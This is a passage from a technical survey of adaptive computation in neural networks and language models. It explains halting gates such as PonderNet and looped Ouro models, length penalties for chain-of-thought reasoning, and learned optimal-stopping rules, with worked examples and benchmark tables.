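The expected number of steps is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2.

PonderNet also averages the losses of the answers, whereas ACT averages the answers themselves. Suppose the losses after the three steps are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3. The expected loss is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48. If the second gate output rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected loss rises by 0.008 and the expected number of steps falls by 0.08. With a penalty of λ per expected step, the change would be worthwhile if λ were above 0.1. Training can calculate both effects exactly, without sampling when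 to stop. Averaging losses also closes Graves's loophole, because a large late answer can no longer outweigh the earlier ones.

Banino and colleagues could therefore have used a direct price, but they argue that simply minimising the number of steps is not necessarily a good objective. They used this instead:

total loss = expected task loss + β × KL(p ‖ geometric prior)

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The geometric prior describes a network that stops with the same probability g at every step, so it runs for 1/g steps on average. A designer who expects a task to need about five steps would set g to 0.2.

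Like an entropy bonus, the KL term encourages the network to give every number of steps some probability, so training continues to compare them. Unlike a penalty on each step, it can also penalise the network for stopping earlier than the prior suggests.

The term is also weak, because Banino and colleagues set β to 0.01. In the example, a prior with g = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The KL divergence is then 0.19, which adds only 0.002 to an expected loss of 0.48. The small weight may explain why the prior mattered so little in the parity task. PonderNet solved the task with every prior tested except g = 0.9, which corresponds to about one step. With g = 0.1, which corresponds to ten steps, the network settled at about three. A designer therefore doesn't have to choose g carefully, but can't use it to set how many steps the trained network runs.

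PonderNet also worked on harder problems than it had seen in training. After learning parity on lists with up to 48 non-zero entries, it was almost perfect on lists with 49 to 96, while ACT performed at chance. It used about five steps on the harder lists, compared with about three in the original parity task. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks, it solved every task in a total of 1,658 steps, while an otherwise similar network trained with ACT needed 10,161.

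PonderNet samples when to stop only after training. At each step, it stops with probability hₙ, so it may spend different amounts of computation on the same question.

### Looped language models

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token once through a stack of different layers. A looped language model passes each token through the same stack several times. The extra loops add computation without adding parameters. They also add no text, unlike the written reasoning that later sections cover.

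Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a family of looped models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They began with eight loops, but training was unstable, so they reduced the maximum to four. The smaller model matches ordinary models with about 4 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Running its layers four times takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion parameters, so looping saves memory more than computation. The exit gate is meant to save computation. It works like PonderNet's halting gate and assigns any leftover probability to the fourth loop.

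Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. In the first, the gate and the language model learn together by minimising

Σ pₜ Lₜ − β × entropy of p

where Lₜ is the loss in predicting the next token after loop t. The entropy term prevents a vicious circle. Later loops usually predict better, so training shifts probability towards them. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which attracts still more probability. Without the entropy term, the gate would end up always choosing the last loop, the opposite of the collapse that length penalties can cause in written reasoning.

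Rewarding entropy is equivalent to using PonderNet's KL term with a uniform prior over the four loops. Zhu and colleagues preferred the uniform prior to a geometric one because it does not favour early exits. This stage therefore does not penalise extra computation. An ideal gate with access to the losses would choose loop t with probability proportional to e^(−Lₜ/β). At β = 0.05, the value for most of the training, a loop with a loss 0.05 lower than another's would be 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, however many loops it took to reach it.

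The second stage brings in the trade-off. Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate, using a target probability of continuing after each loop:

target = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

Here I is the amount by which the latest loop reduced the loss, or zero if it did not, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The 0.005 serves as λ, because the target exceeds one half only if the loop reduces the loss by more than 0.005. The rule is myopic, and it uses the gain from the latest loop to estimate the gain from the next.

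With these constants, a gain of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, but no gain gives 0.44, although Zhu and colleagues intended a value near zero. The gate therefore learns to give continuing a substantial probability even when the latest loop didn't help.

When the model is in use, it adds up the stopping probabilities and exits at the first loop where the total reaches a threshold q. With the probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 from the PonderNet example, the totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so the model would stop at the second loop for q = 0.5 and at the third for q = 0.7. Users can change q without retraining, and for a given q the same input always gets the same number of loops.

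The table gives Ouro's accuracy, in percent, when every input gets the same number of loops. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and OlympiadBench consists of competition problems in science and mathematics.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B tuned for reasoning | OlympiadBench, 2.6B tuned for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
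| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

The fourth loop adds little on average, so a gate could save computation by stopping earlier. Running well beyond the trained limit of four loops lowers performance, especially for the larger reasoning model.

At an average of 2.5 loops, the gate scored about 66% on MMLU after both training stages and about 64% after only the first. Flipping a coin between two and three loops for each question would score about 63.6% with the smaller model, so almost all of the gate's advantage came from the second stage. A simple rule that stopped when the model's internal state was barely changing scored within one or two percentage points of the fully trained gate.

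Zhu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning after the main training, without significant gains. Fast text-generation software assumes that every token takes the same path through the network, an assumption that fails when the number of loops varies. They therefore generated text with all four loops and simulated the exits afterwards, but performance did not improve because generation did not match training.

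### How a gate changes the network it controls

A gate trained together with its network controls when the network stops, and it also controls how much training each depth receives, because the stopping probabilities multiply the losses. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the first step's answer gets only a fifth of the weight.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) separated the two effects in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*. They trained small looped networks on arithmetic problems with up to ten operations, allowing at most six loops. They trained some networks jointly with a gate and others without one. The gateless networks used fixed weights for the six losses, either equal or geometric, and after training they stopped when the leading answer's score exceeded the runner-up's by a set margin. The table gives the smallest average number of loops that reached each accuracy,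 over three training runs.

| Training weights | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, geometric | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Fixed, geometric | Same depth for all | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Set by gate, geometric prior | Simple gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Set by gate, geometric prior | Larger gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |
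| Fixed, equal | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Set by gate, uniform prior | Simple gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |

With geometric weights, the gates did worse than running a gateless network to the same depth on every problem. The gates gave harder problems a higher probability of late stopping, so they had learned something about difficulty, but the answers available at each loop were poor. One network trained with a gate got 75.4% of problems right at an average of 1.59 loops, and running all six loops raised this only to 76.1%. A network trained with fixed weights got every problem right at an average of 1.26 loops.

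To check this explanation, Popescu and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted new gates to them. On a network trained with fixed weights, the new gates came close to full accuracy at a much lower average depth. On a network trained jointly with a gate, a new gate did no better than the original. A gate can therefore be a good stopping rule, but training it jointly with the network can damage the network.

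The results were much closer on Ouro, whose training Popescu and colleagues could not change. They compared its gate with the best of several simple stopping rules on six benchmarks for both model sizes. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, including three where it did both. In three others, the gate was at least as accurate and used fewer loops. Many of the differences were small, and each came from a single run.

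### When adaptive halting beats simpler rules

Which method wins can also depend on how the experimenter chooses the stopping thresholds. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) tested this on the smaller Ouro model, with a preregistered analysis and 8,517 test questions kept sealed until the end. It compared Ouro's gate with a newly trained probe, a small statistical model that predicts whether the current answer will stay the same through all the remaining loops. The probe's inputs include Ouro's confidence and the gate's output.

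Pagadala chose each method's thresholds on separate development questions, using two rules. The looser rule was to pick the threshold that saved the most loops while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. The stricter rule also required the upper end of the estimated range for that loss to be at most one point. The table gives the share of the four-loop computation saved, averaged over three benchmarks.

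| Method | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 33.7% | 23.9% |
| Ouro's gate | 35.9% | 18.6% |
| Untrained convergence test | – | 23.8% |
| Fixed depth, chosen for each benchmark | – | 8.3% |

The gate did better under the looser rule and the probe under the stricter one, and sampling error in the test questions is too small to explain either difference. But on the sealed questions, the looser rule's thresholds lost more than one point of accuracy in five of six cases. Under the stricter rule, every method stayed within the one-point limit, but the probe lost 0.39 points on average and the gate 0.08, so part of the probe's lead came from giving up more accuracy.

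Adaptive halting clearly saved more computation than a fixed depth. A fixed depth has to remove a loop from every question in a benchmark or from none, and under the stricter rule a loop could be removed on only one of the three benchmarks. But a trained probe was not shown to be better than the convergence test, which stops when the probabilities of the possible answers almost stop changing between loops. The two differed by about 0.1 percentage points (95% interval −0.4 to 0.65).

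The probe was also less reliable on unfamiliar questions. On Social IQa, a test of social common sense that was not used to develop the probe, it stopped after two loops on 1,785 of 1,930 questions, and accuracy fell from 43.3% to 40.1%. Ouro's gate lost no accuracy on this test but saved less than 3% of the computation.

Pagadala calculated these savings from stored results of all four loops. Ouro's released code runs every loop before selecting which one's answer to use, so it saves no computation. Popescu and colleagues estimate that stopping at the loop the gate chooses would make the smaller model 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast, depending on the benchmark.

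## How are language models rewarded for reasoning briefly?

Most reasoning language models do their extra thinking in writing, rather than inside the network as a looped model does. Before answering, they generate a chain of thought, in which they try approaches, calculate and check results. Generating each token takes computation.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe LLM reasoning as an MDP. The state is the question plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds the next token. This is close to a metalevel MDP in which the token that ends the reasoning is the "stop" action. But the same network does the reasoning and chooses when to end it, with no separate controller, so a reward for brevity can change how the model reasons as well as how long.

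### Comparing answers to the same question

Training usually relies on questions that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer. The model writes several answers to each question, often eight, and each earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widespread method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each answer with the others in its group:

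advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean is the baseline that policy gradient methods subtract to reduce noise. If six of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and a wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes every token in an answer more or less likely based on the answer's advantage, so a pointless digression in a right answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

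When the reward depends only on correctness and all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Adding a length term to the reward gives right answers of different lengths different advantages, so the model can still learn from the question.

### What each length reward encourages

The simplest length penalty deducts a fixed amount for each token of a right answer:

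R = 1 − λn if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

where n is the number of tokens. If a model is right with probability p(n) after n tokens, its average reward is p(n) × (1 − λn). The classical objective is p(n) − λn, which also charges for thinking that ends in failure. Under the penalty on right answers alone, thinking costs almost nothing when the model will probably fail anyway. Suppose a step of thinking raises the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.06, with λ = 0.06 per step. The classical agent should stop, but here the step raises the average reward from 0.050 to 0.056. Designers accept this distortion partly because a model that pays for failed attempts may learn to give up on hard questions, a problem for a later section.

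*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* gets a similar effect by multiplying the reward by a number slightly below 1, called the discount factor, for every token. With a factor of 0.9999, a correct answer receives a reward of about 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000. The reward never becomes negative, however long the answer is.

A fixed penalty treats the 500th token alike on every question. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, instead compare each right answer with the model's other right answers to the same question:

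R = 1 − α × σ((n − mean length) / standard deviation of length) if right, and 0 if wrong

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 for very short answers to 1 for very long ones. The strength of the penalty, α, is below 1, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. With α = 0.2, a right answer of average length earns 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.946. Shortening answers by that much raises the average reward if the model's success rate falls by less than about 5% in relative terms, for instance from 0.80 to 0.77.

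The standard deviation of answer length depends on the question. If it is 100 tokens for correct answers to one question and 2,000 for another, each token is penalized 20 times less on the second. The average length also falls as the model learns to be brief. An answer that was once shorter than average becomes average, so the model is pushed to keep shortening its answers until the short ones start to be wrong.

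Arora and Zanette prove that the best possible model under this reward is always right, assuming that the model can assign any probabilities to a fixed list of responses for each question and that every list contains a right one. This model always gives the shortest right response, which could be the bare answer with no reasoning. The proof leaves out the reason for thinking, which is that the model can't otherwise find the answer.

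Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from early 2025, also learned from a relative length penalty, but that penalty applied to wrong answers too. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) applies the penalty only to right answers and shifts it to average zero among them. A short right answer still scores higher than a long one, but the group's total reward can rise only if more answers are right.

A third approach lets the user choose the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to be accurate while following a length given in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens". A reward with these two aims can take the form

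R = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − c × |n − requested length|

where c is the deduction for each token too many or too few. A model that maximises this reward departs from the requested length only when doing so improves its chances enough. If it can solve a problem in 300 tokens and the user asks for 1,000, it should fill the remaining 700. A version called L1-Max avoids this by treating the request as an upper limit.

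In either version, the user has to judge how much thinking the problem deserves. *E1* objects that users can't choose a sensible number of tokens without knowing how hard the problem is, and it proposes a setting for relative effort instead. At the highest setting, the model adapts the length of its reasoning to the problem.

### How normalisation can cancel the penalty

GRPO rescales rewards before the model learns from them, so the reward formula does not fully determine what the model learns. Suppose all four answers to a question are right, with lengths of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. With a length penalty of λ = 0.0001 per token, their rewards are 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages would be the same if λ were ten times as high or ten times as low.

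If the 1,000-token answer is wrong, correctness accounts for most of the spread in rewards, and the gap in advantage between the 400-token and 800-token answers shrinks from 1.79 to 0.10. GRPO therefore pushes hardest for brevity on questions the model always gets right, however small the length penalty is.

When Arora and Zanette used this normalisation, length and accuracy both dropped sharply. Their method subtracts the average reward of the other answers but does not divide by the standard deviation. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called DAPO, which skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. Skipping these questions keeps λ meaningful but also removes the length signal from questions the model always solves, where shorter reasoning would probably do the least harm.

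The cancellation is only partial in practice, because many groups contain both right and wrong answers. When Chang and colleagues trained with GRPO at two penalties, 0.0002 and 0.0005 per token, the lower penalty gave a 4.0% larger gain in accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length.

### What the relative penalty achieved

Arora and Zanette trained two models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, that had already learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Each trained on 3,200 problems for about 20 hours. At α = 0.1, the larger model's answers on MATH, a standard set of competition-style problems, shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, α = 0.2 shortened answers from 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by 2%.

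Part of this saving came from training for correctness alone, which shortened the answers even without the penalty (α = 0). The original model had needed more than a page to work out 1 + 1. Compared with the α = 0 version, the model trained with α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school problems and 22% fewer on AIME.

Training the models to imitate their shortest right answers worked less well, giving a worse trade-off between accuracy and length than cutting off the original models at a token limit. The strongest penalty, α = 0.4, shortened the answers so quickly that accuracy fell, probably because the model had no time to adapt.

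### Scoring a chain by what it adds to the answer

None of these rewards measures whether the reasoning helped. A model that knew the answer from the start earns as much as one that worked it out in the same number of tokens. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, tried to reward the help itself. They score a chain of thought by

log p(right answer | question and chain) − log p(right answer | question) − γ log(length)

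The first two terms measure how much more likely the model is to produce the right answer with its own reasoning chain than without it. The third is the penalty for the chain, with γ = 0.1. The model supplies both probabilities, so the method needs no separate network to score the reasoning.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning. A 100-token chain of reasoning raises this to 0.8, and a 20-token chain raises it to 0.7. The long chain gains log 4 = 1.39 and loses 0.46 for its length, for a score of 0.93. The short chain gains 1.25 and loses 0.30, so it scores slightly higher, at 0.95.

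The penalty depends on the logarithm of the length, so going from 10 tokens to 20 adds as much to it as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The computation actually used, however, rises at least in proportion to length. De Sabbata and colleagues found that a proportional penalty also worked, but that the logarithmic one balanced penalty and benefit better when lengths varied a lot.

Training uses expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly learns from the best of its own attempts:

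1. The model writes four chains for each question, guided by a few worked examples.
2. If a chain leads to a wrong answer, the model tries again with the right answer as a hint.
3. The procedure discards chains that still fail and scores the rest.
4. It keeps the highest-scoring chain for each question and trains the original model to imitate it.
5. The improved model writes the chains for the next round, which adds 512 questions.

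### Does the score match the value of computation?

De Sabbata and colleagues modelled their score on the classical value of computation, which also subtracts a penalty for computation from its benefit. But an important part of the score, subtracting the probability of the right answer without a chain, has no effect on which chain is chosen in training, because that probability is the same for all four chains. The choice depends only on how likely each chain makes the right answer and how long the chain is. A chain half as long as another is chosen over it unless the longer one makes the right answer at least 7% more likely.

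The procedure therefore never tests whether thinking was worthwhile. Suppose the model would be right with probability 0.95 without reasoning, and its best chain raises this to 0.99 in ten tokens. The chain gains 0.04, while its length penalty is 0.23. A classical agent would stop at once, but expert iteration still trains the model on this chain if the other three sampled chains are worse. The model can learn to skip its reasoning only when one of the chains it samples is already close to empty.

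The classical value also averages over results the agent can't foresee, using only its current beliefs, whereas the score is calculated from one finished chain and the known correct answer. The score can guide training, but a deployed model can't calculate it and has to rely on what it learned by imitating high-scoring chains.

Making the right answer more likely also doesn't always improve the decision. Raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.99 adds 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, but a model that always gives its most likely answer would already have been right at 0.6. In the classical theory, a computation that doesn't change the choice has no value.

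When whole chains are scored, a chain that finds the answer halfway and then repeats itself gets a single score, so the waste can be detected in training only if the model also happens to write a version without it. But a chain whose first steps help only once later steps build on them gets full credit, whereas the myopic rule would have stopped it too early.

### Results of rational metareasoning

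The experiments tested three models, none specially trained in long reasoning, on school science, common sense, grade-school mathematics and logical deduction questions. The main comparison was with STaR, which uses the same iterative training but selects reasoning chains for correctness alone.

| Model | Prompted to reason | STaR | Rational metareasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.6%, 194 tokens | 63.2%, 157 tokens | 64.7%, 123 tokens |
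| Llama-3-8B | 63.7%, 148 tokens | 63.9%, 120 tokens | 64.4%, 96 tokens |
| Mistral-7B | 57.5%, 183 tokens | 60.1%, 157 tokens | 60.5%, 114 tokens |

Models trained with the new score used 20–27% fewer tokens than those trained with STaR and 36–37% fewer than with prompting, at similar or better accuracy. The comparison with STaR is fairer because both kinds of training shortened the chains. De Sabbata and colleagues did not compare their method with one that kept the shortest correct chain, so it is unclear how much the likelihood term contributed.

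Most of the reduction in tokens came from questions that Phi-2 could answer without reasoning. On these, Mistral's chains averaged 32 tokens, compared with 98 with STaR. On the others, they averaged 125, compared with 149. Mistral may partly have learned which kinds of question need reasoning, since answering directly worked badly in mathematics and deduction. The worked examples also encouraged the pattern, because they used longer reasoning for harder questions.

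The models also used 29–55% fewer tokens than with STaR on MMLU, which was not part of the training, although Llama's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 54.5%. Phi-2 used 35% fewer tokens in US history, where reasoning seemed to do more harm than good, but only 12% fewer in mathematics.

### Deciding whether to write a plan

A model can also decide whether to reason at all before it answers or acts. *ADaPT* (2026) attaches a reward to the token that opens the reasoning and rewards the rest of the answer for correctness as usual. A preference for short answers can then discourage unnecessary reasoning without penalizing every token of a necessary long chain. Users can later make the model reason more or less often by changing how likely that token must be before the model writes it.

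*Learning When to Plan* trains a language model to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, from text descriptions. Each turn, the model can write a new plan before acting or keep following the old one. It is trained to maximize the game's reward minus a penalty for each token in its plans.

In the first stage of training, the smaller model learned to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger model that planned at varying intervals. Reinforcement learning then refined the smaller model's choices. The table gives average scores and the number of tokens generated.

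| Agent | When it plans | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, prompted only | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70 billion parameters, prompted only | Every four turns | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70 billion parameters, prompted only | Every turn | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | Its own choice | 0.210 | 10,819 |
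| 8 billion parameters, both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8 billion parameters, both stages | Its own choice | **0.387** | 1,714 |

Agents that planned every turn scored lower than agents that planned every four turns, even though the score does not count tokens. In a separate navigation task, agents that planned every turn kept doubling back, apparently because each new plan undid the last. Planning too often therefore lowered task reward, so an agent could learn to avoid it without a token penalty. During training without such a penalty, the agents gradually planned less often and more briefly.

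In early trials, explicit penalties on long responses and frequent planning often stopped the agents from planning at all. Later runs that subtracted 0.001 or 0.005 from the reward for each token also made plans fewer and shorter, but scores hardly changed. If each achievement in the game earns a reward of 1, the higher penalty on a 100-token plan cancels half the reward for an achievement, so the agents had a strong reason to cut back.

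*Learning When to Plan* suggests that a well-trained agent internalizes its planning, so it no longer needs to write its plans out. A simpler explanation is that the agents dropped their least useful plans first and kept the ones that mattered. A penalty on computation should have this effect, and the scores would look the same under either explanation.

Preventing a penalized agent from writing any plans would help to separate the two explanations. Its score should hold up if it has internalized its planning, but should fall, perhaps towards the 0.298 of the agent that never planned, if it still relies on the few plans it writes. Researchers could also introduce the penalty at different points in training. If the agent needs time to internalize planning, an early penalty should lower its score more than a late one. A third test would change the game's recipes for tools after training. Habits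 learned under the old recipes would fail, but an agent that writes plans might adapt them.

### Penalising only the redundant part

A penalty on the whole chain of reasoning discourages useful and useless tokens alike. Chang and colleagues looked for the useless ones by finding the sentence where a model first states its final answer. Across four reasoning models, nearly 45% of the reasoning came after that sentence. In one model's answers to MATH problems, the first complete answer matched the final one about 96% of the time. Models repeated themselves just as much after wrong answers as after right ones, so the extra checking seldom corrected a mistake.

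Their reward deducts λ only for tokens in this tail:

R = 1 − λ × (reasoning tokens after the answer first appears) if right, and 0 if wrong

A model does best under this reward by stopping as soon as the answer appears, but it could also earn the full reward by doing all its checking before it states the answer. After training, the share of the smaller model's reasoning that came after the answer had fallen to 14%, compared with 20–28% for five rival methods. Its total reasoning was only slightly shorter than theirs, so it wrote more before the answer than some of them did. That extra text may be useful work that other penalties cut, or it may be checking that the model moved ahead of the answer.

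*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also treats the text after the answer separately. It lowers the advantage of those tokens according to how many new approaches and second thoughts they contain, and adds a penalty on total length.

Crude rewards can still be competitive with these targeted ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025, *DLER*) cut answers off at a length limit, and argue that earlier losses of accuracy came from poor optimisation rather than overly simple penalties. Among other changes, they normalise rewards across each training batch instead of question by question. They report answers over 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than all earlier methods.

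Chang and colleagues tested the released models under the same conditions. The table averages their results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Length reward | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 5,195 | 55.2% | 4,931 |
| Relative length (Arora and Zanette) | 47.6% | 4,060 | 59.2% | 4,041 |
| Requested limit (L1-Max) | 51.4% | 2,436 | 60.8% | 2,773 |
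| Tail only (APR) | 52.0% | 2,449 | 61.6% | 2,137 |
| Cut-off (DLER) | **54.9%** | 2,508 | **64.6%** | 2,196 |

Training with the cut-off gave accuracy about three percentage points higher than training with the tail penalty, at nearly the same length. This doesn't settle which reward is better, because the models also differed in their training data, optimisation and amount of training, and L1 started from a stronger model than APR did.

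Much of the gain over the original models also comes from the test's limit of 8,192 tokens, because a model that reasons more briefly is more likely to finish its answer within the limit. In 351 of 480 attempts on AIME 2024, the smaller original model reached the limit while still reasoning, and 11% of those unfinished attempts already contained the right answer. Under this limit, Arora and Zanette's released 7B model beat the original by four points on average, but when they allowed 32,000 tokens, the penalty slightly lowered their 7B model's accuracy on MATH.

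More detailed targeting of the penalty has so far brought modest gains. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) builds on DECS, a method designed to avoid penalizing necessary reasoning. The paper adds a small text classifier that labels each chunk of reasoning as setting up the problem, carrying out calculations, changing approach, or some combination of these. Chunks that only set up the problem get a 10% smaller penalty, and chunks that repeat an earlier sentence word for word get a 10% larger one.

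On 1,379 questions in mathematics and science, both methods were right 62.07% of the time, but the new method used 3.1% fewer tokens per answer (6,963 instead of 7,188). When the model had 16 attempts at each question, the share of questions it solved at least once rose from 86.1% to 87.7% with the new method.

Penalising repetition alone barely shortened answers, so most of the reduction depended on the lighter penalty for setting up problems. A lighter penalty is an unexpected cause of shorter answers. It possibly has this effect because the method normalises token rewards across all the answers to a question, so changing the penalty on some tokens also changes the advantages of others. Chen and colleagues note this side effect but do not test whether it explains the reduction.

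## Can a stopping rule be learned separately from the reasoning it stops?

Training with the length rewards in the previous section changes the reasoning model. Another approach leaves the model frozen and trains a small second component to interrupt it. At regular points, such as the end of each paragraph, this component either lets the model continue or makes it close its reasoning and answer. Because the component decides only when to stop, its task is an optimal stopping problem, a well-studied kind of decision process.

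### The value of continuing

Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, define the value of a partial chain of thought by a recursion with two terms:

V(s) = max { A(s), E[ V(s′) − λ × tokens in the next paragraph ] }

Here, s is the question plus the reasoning so far, A(s) is the probability that the model would be right if it answered now, and s′ is the state after one more paragraph. This is the classical Bellman equation, with writing another paragraph as the only available computation. Unlike the myopic rule, a rule based on this equation can continue the reasoning even when the next paragraph will help only once later paragraphs build on it.

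Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each paragraph of reasoning reduces the reward by 0.05, and no paragraph after the next one would help. In one trace, the model would be right with probability 0.60 if it stopped now, and the next paragraph is equally likely to raise this to 0.95 or lower it to 0.55. The expected reward is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 for continuing and 0.60 for stopping, so the model should continue. In another trace, the probability is 0.30 and the next paragraph won't change it. Continuing would reduce the expected reward from 0.30 to 0.25, so the model should stop.

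### Why confidence is not enough

Many early-exit methods instead stop as soon as the model's confidence in its current answer passes a threshold. No threshold works for both traces, because any threshold low enough to stop the second also stops the first. A system that stops at low confidence also doesn't have to answer. *OS-Pruner* always returns an answer, but *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) also lets a system stop working on a problem that looks unsolvable within its budget and pass it to a fallback.

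A forecast of whether the model will eventually be right is not enough either. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give the example of two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer. In one, the current answer is right with probability 75%, so stopping gains 25 percentage points. In the other, it is right with probability 25%, so stopping loses 25 points. If the only alternative to stopping is to let the model finish, the value of continuing is

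P(right at the end) − P(right now) − λ × expected further tokens

They also showed how far the two probabilities can diverge. At 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the correct answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that the answer was wrong and suggesting another. The model was right 32.2% of the time when made to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, almost as often as without the false hint.

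Simple confidence rules also do poorly in practice. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compared several stopping rules with a fixed token budget. They tuned each rule so that, on at most 5% of questions, the model would answer correctly with full reasoning but not when stopped early. Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence or agreement between successive answers, saved fewer tokens than the fixed budget in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task.

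Confidence is especially hard to interpret when answers are long. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs often open with standard imports and function declarations, so a model's confidence in the first 20 tokens reveals little about whether the program will work. Even in mathematics and science, DEER, a confidence-based stopping rule, lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 80.2% to 68.6%.

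### How much a threshold can lose

Ehab and colleagues prove that a confidence threshold can be worse than the optimal rule by any factor, even when the threshold is the best possible and the confidence is exactly right. Their proof uses two situations that a threshold rule cannot distinguish.

Suppose the two situations are equally likely and λ = 0.1 per step. In both, the current answer is right with probability 0.01. In the first, one more step is certain to produce the right answer. In the second, the model will reason for nine more steps and end with a wrong answer.

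| Rule | First situation | Second situation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue only in the first | 0.90 | 0.01 | **0.455** |
| Stop in both | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Continue in both | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.00 |

A threshold rule has to treat both situations alike, so it earns at most 0.01, while the optimal rule earns about 45 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the initial probability shrinks. The absolute loss is always less than 1, because a rule can stop at once and earn at least zero, and no rule can earn more than 1. The optimal rule depends on which situation applies, so a learned rule can come close to it only if the reasoning so far contains some sign of whether more will help.

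### Training on every possible stopping point

To train such a rule, Ehab and colleagues had a frozen model solve about 40,000 mathematics problems. After each paragraph, they made a copy of the model give a final answer, and they graded it. This produced a reward for stopping at every point of every trace: 1 or 0 for correctness, minus λ for each token so far. The stopping rule, OS-Pruner, outputs a probability of stopping after each paragraph, and training maximises

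Σᵢ P(stop after paragraph i) × (correctnessᵢ − λ × tokensᵢ)

As with PonderNet, training averages over all the stopping points instead of sampling one. Because the reasoner doesn't change, the same graded answers can be reused throughout training. Collecting these answers for a model with 7 billion parameters took about four days on four A100 GPUs.

The rule reads the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model predicts its next token. It consists of a small output layer and retrained copies of the model's last two layers. With a low λ, training from scratch often got stuck on a rule that always let the model finish, so Ehab and colleagues started with a higher λ and lowered it in stages.

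The table compares OS-Pruner with a threshold on predicted correctness that uses the same network design. Each entry gives accuracy and the average number of reasoning tokens. DRPO-7B is a version of R1-Distill-7B that other researchers had trained to reason briefly.

| Model and benchmark | Full reasoning | Correctness threshold | OS-Pruner |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, GSM8K | 88.7%, 1,219 | 87.5%, 724 | 88.0%, 496 |
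| R1-Distill-7B, MATH-500 | 77.4%, 3,377 | 76.9%, 2,247 | 78.1%, 1,325 |
| R1-Distill-7B, AIME | 48.0%, 9,873 | 47.9%, 9,846 | 47.1%, 9,190 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 93.4%, 278 | 92.4%, 237 | 92.7%, 223 |
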